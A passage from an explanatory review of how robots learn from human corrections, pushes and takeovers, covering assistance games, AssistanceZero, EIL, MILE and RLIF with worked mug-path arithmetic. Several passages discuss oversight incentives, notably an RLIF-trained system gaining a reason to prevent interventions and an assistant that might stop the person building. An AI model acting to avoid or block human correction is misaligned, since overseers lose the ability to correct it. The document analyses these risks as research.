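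The gap of 0.07 reflects the single estimate and the other shortcuts. It doesn't show that a robot loses little by ignoring future pushes, because the complete solution was a full QMDP calculation, which ignored them too. That solution kept a belief over two possible values of θ, 0 and 1, and started with a probability of 0.1 on the correct one. Losey and colleagues chose α so that both methods would have the same estimate after the first push. To measure the loss from ignoring future pushes, they would have had to solve the original POMDP, which they did not do.

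In the main version of this simulation, the person pushed whenever the robot strayed too far from the desired path. A robot with a bad plan was bound to get informative pushes, so probing could probably add little.

Another simulation tested whether the robot needs to learn weights. It compared the learning robot with one that only adopted the bent path as its new plan, so that each push repaired just one stretch. In a task where the person wanted the cup kept away from a laptop, the learning robot followed the desired path by itself after four corrections, while the other robot needed more.

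### Tests with people

Losey and colleagues ran two studies on a robot arm with seven joints. The first, which Bajcsy and colleagues had already reported in 2017, compared the learning arm with one that gave way to pushes and then returned to its path. Ten people, all with technical backgrounds, did three tasks twice with each version. The arm carried a cup and made a different mistake in each task: it tilted the cup, held it too high or passed over a laptop.

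The learning arm needed significantly less force and less time in contact with the person, and its paths were closer to the desired ones. Participants also rated both versions on seven-point scales, where higher scores are better:

| | Arm that returns to its path | Learning arm |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Took little effort to correct | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with the person | 1.80 | 4.80 |
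| Was predictable | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The difference in predictability was not significant. One participant said that after a hard enough push the arm would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly.

The second study compared the two update rules with twelve people. In one task only the cup's height was wrong, and in the other its angle was wrong too. The one-feature rule led to fewer weight changes in the wrong direction in both tasks. When both features were wrong, it also gave final weights closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, it did better on the angle, which had been right from the start, but worse on the height. The rules did not differ significantly in how long or how hard people pushed. Participants thought the one-feature arm learned the wrong thing less often, but they knew which rule they were using, which may have affected their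 answers.

In both studies, the researchers made corrections easy to get by choosing the goal, showing participants the correct path and telling them to correct the arm. In the first study, they also asked participants to touch the arm as little as possible. People at home might tolerate a mug that is slightly too high, as the person in the mug example does on the middle path. The studies give good evidence that an arm should learn from pushes, but neither included an arm that predicted pushes, so they do not test whether an arm should leave pushes out of its plans.

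### Corrections that only make sense together

The update treats each push as separate evidence, so it would misinterpret the pushes in Li and colleagues' grocery-bag task. The person's best option there is to push one arm towards the goal, which briefly squeezes or stretches the bag, then push the other to restore the bag's shape.

Li and colleagues instead score a whole series of K pushes. In the notation used above, the score under a given θ is

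D(θ) = Σ ρ^(K−k) θ·Φ(ξ_k) − λ Σ ‖u_k‖²

where u_k is the k-th push, ξ_k is the path after it, and ρ gives older pushes less weight. The robot compares this with D*(θ), the best score that any series of K pushes could have reached under the same θ. The probability of the person's pushes is approximately e^(D(θ) − D*(θ)). Even the best series squeezes or stretches the bag for a moment, so doing this briefly is only weak evidence that the person does not mind. Finding D* is slow, but the robot can do it before the task starts.

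Nine people tested this on two real arms, and the robot had to pick the right θ from three candidates. It was correct 82% of the time when it considered the whole series of pushes and 31% when it treated each push separately, which is no better than guessing. A third method, which used only the final path after all the corrections, reached 53%. Fifteen other people corrected simulated robots in a web browser. The final path was about as informative as the series with one robot, because people could fix nearly everything, but much less informative with two.

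Li and colleagues improved what the robot learns from corrections, but it still replans after each push without predicting the next one.

Wang and Fitzgerald also question how much a robot should infer from a correction. They assume only that the corrected path is better than the plan it replaced, not that it is ideal. They found that comparing the two paths point by point revealed people's goals more accurately than comparing whole-path averages. A neural network also did far better than a weighted sum of features, the form of reward that Losey and colleagues use. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned values to control a robot.

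### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Some preferences are hard to express by pushing a robot's arm. A person who drags the arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these could have been the purpose. Bajcsy and colleagues expected that robots with many such features would probably need to gather information actively to find out what the person meant, but their own method never gathers information this way.

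In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the robot repeats the same motion while a person rearranges the scene in an extended-reality display until the motion is acceptable. Because the robot's motion stays the same, only the object that moved can explain why the motion became acceptable. People can also change an object's properties, for example by swapping an empty cup for a full one.

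Their system, FERRET, learns from a series of such edits or from a series of arm positions, each running from a bad situation to a good one. In one test a cup stood next to the laptop, and only the laptop mattered. When the training data came from moving the arm, all the models learned to avoid the place where the laptop and cup had been, rather than the laptop itself. When the data came from moving the laptop, a model that received the position of each object relative to the robot's hand learned roughly the right rule. Two other versions of FERRET, which had to infer these relations, marked too wide an area as bad.

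In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The two versions that worked out relations for themselves were better at ignoring the laptop when the cup was closed. Ngui and colleagues produced all the training data themselves and plan to study how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

On a real table, moving the laptop would also clear the robot's path. A robot that predicted such edits could come to rely on them, as it could on pushes, and keep to a bad path because it expects someone to move whatever is in the way.

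## Planning for corrections as help and as evidence

In the mug example, the arm that plans alone stays on the middle path because its plan doesn't include the push that would show it where to go. People rarely plan this way when they help each other. A removal worker who doesn't know where a sofa belongs will put it somewhere sensible and expect the owner to object if it's in the wrong place. If corrections are likely, a good assistant should plan for them.

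### A reward that only the person knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a two-player game. It builds on *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a robot watches a person and works out which reward would explain their behaviour. A robot that adopted this reward as its own might learn to want coffee in the morning. The designer can prevent this by giving the robot the fixed aim of increasing the person's reward.

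A harder problem is that the method assumes people act as though the robot were not there. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is and let it try.

In the game, the person and the robot both see the state s and choose actions a_H and a_R at each step. They receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Only the person knows the reward parameter θ, but each player sees what the other does. Because they share the reward, the person gains from teaching and the robot from learning, so the designer doesn't have to reward teaching or learning separately. The off-switch game, in which a robot decides whether to let a person turn it off, uses the same framework.

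Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the best pair of policies by imagining a coordinator who instructs both players without knowing θ. The coordinator gives the person a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. This turns the game into a POMDP whose hidden states are combinations of s and θ. The players can therefore act optimally using only the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

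### Choosing when to learn

Shah, Freire and colleagues argued for combining learning and acting in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). They compared this with *reward learning*, in which one part of the system works out what the person wants and another part acts on that conclusion.

On the podcast TalkRL, Rohin Shah explained the difference with the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She is at the office, so the robot can't yet ask whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but all three pies use the same crust. A robot that learns and acts in one process can make the crust, ask Alice about the filling when she gets home, and then finish the pie. A reward-learning robot cannot form this plan, because it learns and acts in separate parts, and the part that acts cannot ask questions. Alternating between the two parts doesn't help, since neither can plan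 around what the other will do.

The QMDP robot from the previous section also learns while it acts, and it would make the crust first because this is right for every pie. But it would have no reason to ask about the filling, because it plans as if it will soon find out anyway.

A combined process also lets the robot ask only useful questions. Shah described a household robot that tries to learn everything about θ and asks Alice where she would hide if aliens landed from Mars. A robot that considers its future actions can put off this question until a landing seems likely. The robot can also learn from what people do during a task. If it sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl.

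Shah and colleagues found that the two approaches are equivalent if all communication comes before any action. They differ with corrections, because a push comes during the task and the robot can plan for it beforehand.

### The mug example with full planning

Let p be the arm's probability that the person wants the high path. In the last round, the high path is worth 10 if this is right and 2 if it is wrong, after subtracting the effort of a push. Its average value is therefore 2 + 8p. The low path is worth 10 − 8p and the middle path 7, so the best the arm can expect is

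V(p) = max(7, 2 + 8p, 10 − 8p)

This is 7 when p is one half and 10 when the arm is certain either way. In the first round, p is one half, and the person's response to the high path will make the arm certain. The values of the two choices over both rounds are then

Q(high) = 6 + 10 = 16

Q(middle) = 7 + 7 = 14

The low path is also worth 16. A full planner therefore commits to the high or low path, giving up 1 point in the first round to gain 3 in the second. Some planners for self-driving cars use similar reasoning when they nudge other drivers to see how they react.

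With only one round left, the arm takes the middle path unless it is more than 62.5% sure which of the other two paths the person wants.

### A person who teaches

The person in this calculation considers only the current round. Someone who looks further ahead may accept a worse result now in order to teach the robot.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees the choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ ranges from 0 to 1.

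Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so someone working alone would make two staples. But a robot that saw this would infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, while someone working alone would do so only at 0.5.

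They also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. The person steered a robot around a grid for the first half, and the robot then continued alone from a random position. A person who ignored the robot's need to learn went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there. In their example, a person who was teaching visited both rewarding areas. Across 500 random preferences, robots learned more from the teaching person and chose better actions afterwards. The teacher was a program with a model of how the robot learned, so the result shows that teaching can help but doesn't show how well ordinary people teach.

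In the mug example, a person who is teaching the arm would push it when it takes the middle path in the first round. Pushing yields 9 − 4 = 5 in that round, compared with 7 for staying silent. But the direction of the push shows which path the person wants, so the second round is worth 10 instead of 7. The total is 15 with the push and 14 without it. In the last round there is nothing left to teach, so the person stays silent if the arm takes the middle path.

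| The arm's first path | With a short-sighted person | With a teaching person |
|---|---|---|
| High or low | 16 | 16 |
| Middle | 14 | 15 |

The arm should still commit to the high or low path, but its gain from doing so shrinks from 2 points to 1. When the person is willing to teach, the arm has less reason to make a mistake in order to learn.

The two could do better still by agreeing on a signal. Suppose they decide in advance that, on the middle path, a push means low and silence means high. Someone who wants the low path gets 5 and then 10, while someone who wants the high path gets 7 and then 10, for an average of 16, which is as good as committing. But if the arm assumes this agreement and the person doesn't know about it, a short-sighted person's silence will always send the arm along the high path in the second round, and the average falls to 13.

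A weakness in the theory of the game is that the best pair of policies depends on the players coordinating beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call programming both of them to do so "clearly infeasible in reality". *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which studies games where the person moves first and the robot responds, notes that the robot's belief update depends on both the person's whole policy and the action it sees. The robot learns nothing from silence on the middle path if the person is short-sighted, but that silence resolves its uncertainty if the two have agreed on a signal.

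### Building houses in Minecraft

Researchers had previously solved assistance games only in small settings, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues worked on a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together out of blocks in a simplified version of Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the finished house.

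Each correct action on a block adds 1 to the reward the person and the assistant share, and each incorrect one subtracts 1. The person has no separate way to make corrections. Breaking a misplaced block repairs the house and gives the assistant evidence about the plan, much as a push does with the mug.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant to respond as well as possible to a fixed model of the person. Their algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and go by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can work out the result of any move from the rules of the game. The Minecraft assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks are correct, so a neural network has to predict both. From the history of the game, h, the network produces four outputs:

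- probabilities for the assistant's next action
- an estimate of the total future reward
- probabilities for the type of block that belongs in each position
- probabilities for the person's next action

The search starts by trying an action for the assistant. It then draws an action for the person from the network's predictions and works out the new state of the house. Adding both actions to the history gives h′, from which the network makes new predictions. The search estimates the reward for this step as

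R̂ = Σ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) · p̂(θ | h′)

where θ is a possible plan for the house, the sum runs over all such plans, and p̂ is the network's probability for each. The search continues from h′, repeats the process many times and favours the assistant actions that lead to the highest average reward.

Using h′ makes this an anticipating planner. If the imagined person breaks a block at the top of a wall, the network can revise its prediction for the rest of the wall during the search. The search can then account for what the assistant would do with this new information, which QMDP leaves out.

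### What the assistant learned

Laidlaw and colleagues first tested the assistant with a simulated person on houses it had not seen in training. They compared it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely if they led to higher reward than expected.

| Assistant | House completed | The person's block actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
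| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Most of the blocks PPO placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build very little. This resembles the turn-off phenomenon in control theory, because an assistant that places no blocks gives the person nothing to correct.

To encourage the PPO-trained assistant to act, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding it only for the blocks it placed. They warn that this "could be dangerous" because the assistant might then benefit if it stopped the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

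The AssistanceZero assistant did just as well when it stopped searching after training and chose actions directly from the network. Any anticipation of the person's moves was by then part of the network, so a designer had no explicit plan to inspect. Removing the assistant's memory had a much larger effect. In a separate test, it cut the assistant's share of the house from 25.2% to −0.6%, meaning its mistakes outweighed its correct blocks.

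Laidlaw and colleagues also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants based on imitation. One predicted what the person would do and acted when it was confident. The other received further training to copy a human expert who had worked as an assistant. A more realistic simulated person needed 245 block actions to build alone. The two imitation-based assistants reduced this to 240 and 241, while AssistanceZero reduced it to 179.

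Sixteen people then built houses alone, with AssistanceZero, with the assistant that copied an expert, and with a human expert. They needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On average, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0.

Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one case the assistant had built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant worked out the correct height and broke the others.

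An assistant doesn't need to have planned for the correction to behave this way. A QMDP assistant, which Laidlaw and colleagues did not test, could also revise its belief after the person breaks a block and then remove the rest. The comparison with PPO doesn't isolate the benefit of anticipation either, because PPO also trained on the total reward from games in which the simulated person responded to its actions. The experiments show that an anticipating planner can work in a complex task and help real people, but they don't show how much of its success comes from anticipation.

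The assistant's reward also included no penalty for the person's effort, although Laidlaw and colleagues counted how many actions people took. A misplaced block subtracted 1 and the person added 1 by breaking it, so an assistant that expected a quick repair lost little except time.

### The difficulty of solving the game

Shah said on TalkRL that an ideal assistant would have to keep a probability for every reward function the person might have and update all of these probabilities as it watches the person. This is impossible for most real tasks.

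The coordinator's problem also grows quickly. If the person has five possible actions and θ has ten possible values, the coordinator has 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, rules to consider for the person at each step. The method in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the person already knows θ to avoid this exponential growth and still find the best solution. It can also handle people who don't always choose the best action. In the larger problems it made solvable, the person taught the robot, and the robot interpreted the person's actions as teaching.

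Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study games repeated over many rounds, in which the person's preferences may change. The assistant sees the reward for what the two players did, but it can't work out what other actions would have earned. They developed the first provably efficient learning algorithms for these games and showed that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible result is computationally intractable.

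These results rule out perfect solutions to many assistance games, but approximate solutions can still be useful. AssistanceZero also shows a way around the time limit that led Losey and colleagues to use simpler methods for their robot arm. It does the slow planning during training, so the trained network can choose actions without a search.

### When the model of the person is wrong

An anticipating planner also has to predict what the person will do, and its plans may fail if those predictions are wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several models of people building houses alone. Two of them, which learned to build by maximising reward, completed at least 99% of the house in ten minutes, while real people completed 80%. Assistants trained with these two models performed worst overall.

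Other models learned to imitate five people from 18 recorded games. They predicted individual actions much better, but their small errors accumulated, and the best model completed only about 41% of the house in ten minutes. Adding a search for rewarding actions to an imitation model raised this to 75%. Laidlaw and colleagues used this combined model to train the assistant they tested with real people. So a modest amount of data was enough to make a useful model, at least for a task in which people could see exactly what to build.

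People may also be unsure what they want. Someone watching a robot arm carry their coffee may only then discover how low they want the mug. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies simulated people who choose repeatedly among options while learning which ones are good. A robot with the right model of this learning helped most of them. But a robot that assumed they already knew the best option and sometimes chose another by mistake could leave them worse off than with no help. This is a problem for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes the person knows θ from the start.

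Even with a good model, an assistant can act on its guess too soon. *MindZero* (2026) tests helpers that watch a person moving coloured blocks and guess which two the person wants to put together. A helper that waits too long saves the person little time, but one that commits early to the wrong pair can incur a large penalty.

In the mug example, committing to the high or low path gives a better average score than the middle path only if the probability p that the person is watching is above two thirds, as the previous section showed. A full planner that knows p can take the middle path whenever p is lower, so its average score never falls below 14.

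The arm can still lose by getting p wrong. If it estimates p at 0.9 when the true value is 0.4, it will commit and average 12.4 instead of 14. But an arm that ignores future corrections also assumes something about the person, namely that p is zero.

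## Treating each intervention as a failure to be made rarer

An assistance-game planner needs a model of what each correction means. Researchers who treat interventions as failures start from the simpler fact that a person stepped in at a certain moment. Their approach suits tasks where people can recognise mistakes but are not good at fixing them. For example, a passenger who has never driven can tell when a car is too close to the kerb.

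### How good corrections are

The usual alternative is imitation. In *behavioural cloning*, a system learns from recorded demonstrations to copy what a person did in each state. Its small errors lead it into states that the demonstrations do not cover, where it makes larger ones. With the DAgger algorithm, an expert provides the right action for the states the system itself reaches. In a variant, HG-DAgger, the person watches and takes over at will, and the system learns to copy what they do while they are in control. All these methods depend on the person acting well.

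The analysis in *Q-OIL* suggests that people often act poorly when they take over. It covers about 40,000 steps during which the eight participants had control. The researchers first trained a program to do each task well and used its Q-values as a yardstick. The only reward came at the goal and was discounted, so the Q-value of an action showed how many steps would remain after it. They divided the steps remaining after the person's action, a, by the steps remaining after the best action from the same state, a*:

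score = n(s, a) / n(s, a*)

The best action scores 1, and higher scores are worse. Corrections averaged 3.16, compared with 1.91 for the actions in people's demonstrations. In 30.1% of the stretches under human control, the robot ended up further from the goal than it was when the person took over.

The equipment may explain some of this. Participants steered a simulated arm with a desktop controller while watching two camera views, and someone pushing a real arm by hand might do better. People also had their own ways of doing the tasks. If the robot is learning to grasp an object from the right and a person corrects it by grasping from the left, a robot that copies the correction learns a mixture of the two.

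Even a skilled correction can come too late to teach the right lesson. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the expert takes over just before the crash, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path.

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of delay on a simulated humanoid, with a program as the expert. At each step, the error was the squared difference between the learner's action and the expert's. The expert took over once the total error in a recent window exceeded a threshold, so a higher threshold meant a later takeover. They then trained HG-DAgger on three sets of expert data of equal size. The learner earned an average reward of 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones. Its runs also ended early about three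 times as often with long delays as with short ones.

In driving tests, human experts sometimes intervened late, though no one had told them to. They either did not react in time or waited to see whether the car would recover by itself.

### Learning from silence

A system can learn from an expert's recoveries how to get out of trouble, but not how to avoid it. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a learner that starts by choosing left or right. Left leads to a state where the expert always takes over, and right does not. If the learner trains only on the expert's recoveries, it can copy them perfectly and still go left every time, because its data contain nothing about the first choice.

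Their method, EIL, also learns from the times when the expert does nothing. It assumes that the expert considers some actions good enough in each state and stays silent while the robot keeps to them, even if the expert would have acted differently. The robot learns a cost C(s, a) for each action and always picks the action with the lowest cost. Three rules shape the cost:

- C(s, a) ≤ B for actions that the expert let pass
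- C(s, a) > B for the last few actions before a takeover
- C(s, a) < C(s, a′) for each action a that the expert took and every alternative a′

B is a fixed threshold, and training reduces the amount by which the costs break these rules. The comparison between a and a′ is ordinary imitation. The rules about B use only the timing of takeovers, and Spencer and colleagues show that they can be learned from presses of a stop button alone.

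They tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale model car learning a sharp right turn. The method marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. The car learned to avoid collisions after 311 steps of expert control. HG-DAgger needed only 223, but its car weaved because its data consisted largely of abrupt recoveries. On a measure of jerky steering, it scored 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human driver. Behavioural cloning still led to collisions after 1,680 steps of demonstration. On the physical car, learning from the times the expert did not intervene made the driving smoother but did not reduce the amount of expert control needed to avoid collisions. In simulation, however, EIL needed the least help from the expert.

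When the simulated expert stepped in very early, it used more effort and kept the car from making mistakes it could have learned from. When the expert hardly ever stepped in, the car had almost nothing to learn from. In a separate racing game, the expert's standards varied between similar-looking situations, and the learner's performance levelled off early.

EIL also has trouble with late takeovers, because it can count the dangerous driving before them as good enough. In a highway simulation by Zhu and colleagues, where a human expert often took over late, every run by the car trained with EIL ended early, in a crash or otherwise, compared with 85% of runs for HG-DAgger. On a roundabout, EIL did better than HG-DAgger, with 30% of runs ending early compared with 36%.

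Zhu and colleagues reduced the highway figure to 34% by asking the expert how late each takeover had been. The expert chose one of four levels, from a minor mistake to an unavoidable crash. The system then compared stretches of driving. A stretch that drew a takeover must have been worse than one that an equally or more attentive expert let pass. Rating the takeovers is extra work for the expert, who can do it after the driving is over.

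### Modelling when a person steps in

A person may also stay silent because a correction is not worth the effort. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) gives the example of a household robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. Someone watching is more likely to take over if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because the likely result is worse. Their decision also depends on what they expect the robot to do next.

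MILE puts these considerations into a formula. If a is the action the person would take and a′ is the action they expect from the robot, the probability that they step in is

Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

E is the average over the robot actions the person thinks possible, and c is the effort of stepping in. The function Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the expected gain matches the effort.

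In the mug example, a push on the opposite path gains 6 and takes 4 from the person. If the person correctly predicts the arm's path, the formula gives about a 98% chance of a push (Φ(2) ≈ 0.98). On the middle path, a push gains only 2, so the chance is about 2%. A learner using this model would therefore not mistake the lack of a push on the middle path for evidence that the person likes that path best.

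The robot does not know the person's Q-values. Like Losey and colleagues, MILE assumes that the probability of the person taking an action is proportional to e raised to that action's Q-value, so the difference between two actions' Q-values equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. One neural network learns these probabilities and serves as the robot's new policy. Another learns what the person expects the robot to do. Training adjusts both networks to predict when the person stepped in, and also adjusts the policy to predict what the person did.

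After 15 episodes of data in each of four simulated tasks, MILE matched or beat every other method Korkmaz and Bıyık tried. But the simulated people stepped in according to MILE's own formula, which gave it an advantage. A test in which a real person corrected a robot arm is better evidence. The arm had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole, starting with a policy that could not do it. After four rounds of three corrected attempts each, it succeeded 80% of the time, while the imitation methods struggled to improve.

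In a further study with ten people, MILE predicted interventions better than a neural network without the formula, and better than always guessing that nobody would step in. But the formula uses only the current state, whereas people may wait to see whether the robot recovers. It also assumes that people can accurately predict what the robot will do.

### Learning from the takeover alone

EIL and MILE both use the person's actions as well as the timing. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) does not instruct the system to copy the person. The paper describes a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that imitates the driver learns to slam on the brakes, but it would be much better for the car to learn to avoid situations that require such hard braking.

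RLIF, which stands for reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, works as follows:

1. The system starts with a policy and, if available, a few demonstrations. Every action in the demonstrations gets a reward of 0.
2. The system acts while a person watches. If the person takes over at time t, the system's action at time t − 1 gets a reward of −1. All other actions get 0, including the person's own.
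3. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains on all the data so far, looking for the policy with the highest total reward.
4. The system acts again with the new policy, and the cycle repeats.

The penalty falls on a single action, but the value function also lowers the value of earlier actions that lead to it. Suppose a takeover becomes unavoidable once the car drifts out of its lane. If the penalty comes 20 steps after the drift and the discount factor is 0.99, the drift has a value of −0.99²⁰, or about −0.82. Staying in the lane has a value of 0 if it leads to no takeover. The car therefore learns to stay in its lane without any demonstrations of how to do so.

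### What the guarantee requires

Luo and colleagues proved a limit on how badly this can go. In their model, the person controls the system with a policy π_exp, which may be poor, but judges it with the Q-values of a reference policy π_ref, which may be much better. The person steps in with probability β, which is more than one half, when they judge their own action to be better than the system's by more than a margin δ, and with probability 1 − β otherwise. Luo and colleagues also assume that π_exp and π_ref are both among the policies that best avoid interventions.

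Let V* be the highest total reward possible in the real task, and let V_ref and V_exp be the rewards that π_ref and π_exp would earn. If the learner finds a policy that avoids interventions as well as possible, its own reward V satisfies

V* − V ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

where ε measures how often its actions differ from those of the person's two policies. The corresponding limit for DAgger has V* − V_exp in place of the minimum. Suppose the best possible reward is 100, the person judges by a policy worth 90 but controls the system like one worth 40, and the last term is 5. The guarantee is then 85 for RLIF and 35 for DAgger.

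These are worst cases, so they do not prove that RLIF will do better on any particular task. The last term can also be large, since it is 100 times δε when γ is 0.99. An overseer who lets many small errors pass therefore weakens the guarantee considerably.

The condition for stepping in also fits real people imperfectly. *Q-OIL* tried to predict its participants' interventions from how much worse the robot's current action was than the expert's. This model caught 45% of the interventions, and 11% of its predictions were right. Stalled progress tended to prompt interventions, and a model based on it caught 61% of them, with 18% of its predictions right.

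### Good judges with poor control

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on three simulated tasks: turning a pen with a robotic hand, walking on two legs and hopping on one. Programs of varying skill served as overseers. A score of 100 matches a reference expert, and these are the results with the least skilled overseers:

| | Pen | Walking | Hopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer's own score | about 10 | about 20 | about 15 |
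| RLIF | 64.0 | 102.9 | 108.0 |
| RLIF with takeovers at random times | 28.3 | 19.1 | 75.1 |
| HG-DAgger | 28.5 | 11.9 | 25.2 |
| DAgger | 8.9 | 12.4 | 19.5 |
| Behavioural cloning | 54.1 | 44.5 | 64.8 |

DAgger and HG-DAgger copied a poor overseer, which limited their performance, while RLIF far surpassed the overseer on every task. RLIF started with 10 to 50 demonstrations from expert recordings, so it did not learn everything from takeovers. But it did much worse when the takeovers came at random times, so their timing must have carried useful information.

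The overseers in these tests also had excellent judgement. In the walking task, the overseer scored only about 20 when it controlled the walker itself, but it decided when to step in using the Q-values of a program that scored about 110. When Luo and colleagues used the Q-values of a program that scored about 60 instead, RLIF's score fell from 102.9 to 66.8. With those of a program that scored about 10, it fell to 33.6. RLIF can therefore work with an overseer who does the task badly, but the overseer must be able to tell good behaviour from bad.

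A human operator also trained a real robot arm with RLIF, starting from five imperfect demonstrations. After about 20 minutes of training, the arm fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in all 20 test attempts. It learned to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate.

Others have had less success with little data. When four people supervised simulated robots for *Q-OIL*, RLIF failed to learn one task within 8,000 steps and another within 12,000. A method that also received the true task reward failed, so the short training time was probably part of the problem. Korkmaz and Bıyık found RLIF unreliable when it had only a few interventions to learn from.

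Inconsistent timing of interventions makes learning harder. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked two operators to watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would step in. More than half of the marked moments differed by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. RLIF would therefore penalise different actions for the same mistake.

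Newer methods change the penalty to allow for this. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads it over several actions before each takeover, with the largest share on the last one. Zhang and colleagues keep the penalty on one action but learn the range of results that may follow it, and their robots favour actions whose bad outcomes are mild. Both methods also reward the robot for completing the task. Zhang and colleagues set this reward at 10 and the takeover penalty at 1, although the robot also gets credit for successes that a person rescued. Their method's success rate was 22% higher than RLIF's.

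### Drivers who adjust their own cars

In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) tested learning from takeovers with 43 regular users of driver assistance. The participants sat in a moving simulator while the system controlled the car's speed on a winding country road. They could override the system with the pedals or change its target speed.

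An example from real roads shows why copying such overrides would be a mistake. As a car slowed for two successive drops in the speed limit, the driver pressed the accelerator four times. The driver explained afterward that they wanted the car to slow down later and more smoothly. A car that repeated the four bursts of acceleration would have done the opposite.

Schwager and colleagues used the driver's speeds only as a rough guide. Because people react late, the system extended each pedal override backwards in time by half its length, up to three seconds. Because people tend to overreact, it then averaged the driver's speeds with its own and smoothed the result. The car used the new speeds on the next trip along the same road, and the driver could correct them again.

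Interventions were active for 54.68% of driving time with the original system and 22.97% with the one that learned. Part of this drop comes from how Schwager and colleagues counted interventions. With the original system, a changed target speed counted for as long as it was active, while the learning system remembered the change and only new ones counted. Time spent on pedal overrides, a fairer comparison, fell from 22.3% to 12.0%. Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and 34 of the 43 drivers preferred the system that learned.

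Everyone used the original system first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The system also learned from accidental overrides, and drivers found it irritating to undo the results. RLIF would have rewarded the system for avoiding interventions, but this system received no such reward, so the study does not test RLIF. But it shows that a system can learn enough from takeovers by drivers who are not expert teachers to make later takeovers rarer, and that drivers can be happier as a result.

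### What the overseer has to notice

RLIF could train the arm in the mug example, because it needs no feedback except the pushes. Suppose the arm makes many trips for someone who wants the high path. The person pushes the arm when it takes the low path, which gives it a penalty of 1, and it soon stops taking that path. The person doesn't push on the high or middle path, so both give a reward of 0. The arm therefore has no reason to prefer the high path, even though it is worth 10 and the middle path only 7.

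As before, the person would also push on the middle path if a push took only 1 point from them. The high path would then be the only one without a penalty, and the arm would learn exactly what the person wanted. Treating interventions as failures therefore works when the overseer steps in often enough to separate the right behaviour from behaviour they merely tolerate. Otherwise, the learner may settle on behaviour that is still wrong but doesn't get corrected.

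Experiments can also give people reasons to intervene that they would not have at home. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* uses data from 120 participants who believed they would earn a bonus for each successful robot trial.

The overseer must also step in for reasons related to the task. A driver who brushes a pedal by accident gives the same signal as one who dislikes the car's speed, and RLIF would penalise the car's last action in both cases. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes RLIF as assuming "a specific, highly informative intervention strategy". The overseer has to notice when the system is doing worse than it should and intervene more often than not.

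## Learning as if interventions did not happen

A system trained with RLIF loses a point each time someone takes over, which gives it a reason to prevent interventions. Under the fourth view, an intervention changes what the system does at the time, but the system learns as if nobody had stepped in, which removes that reason.

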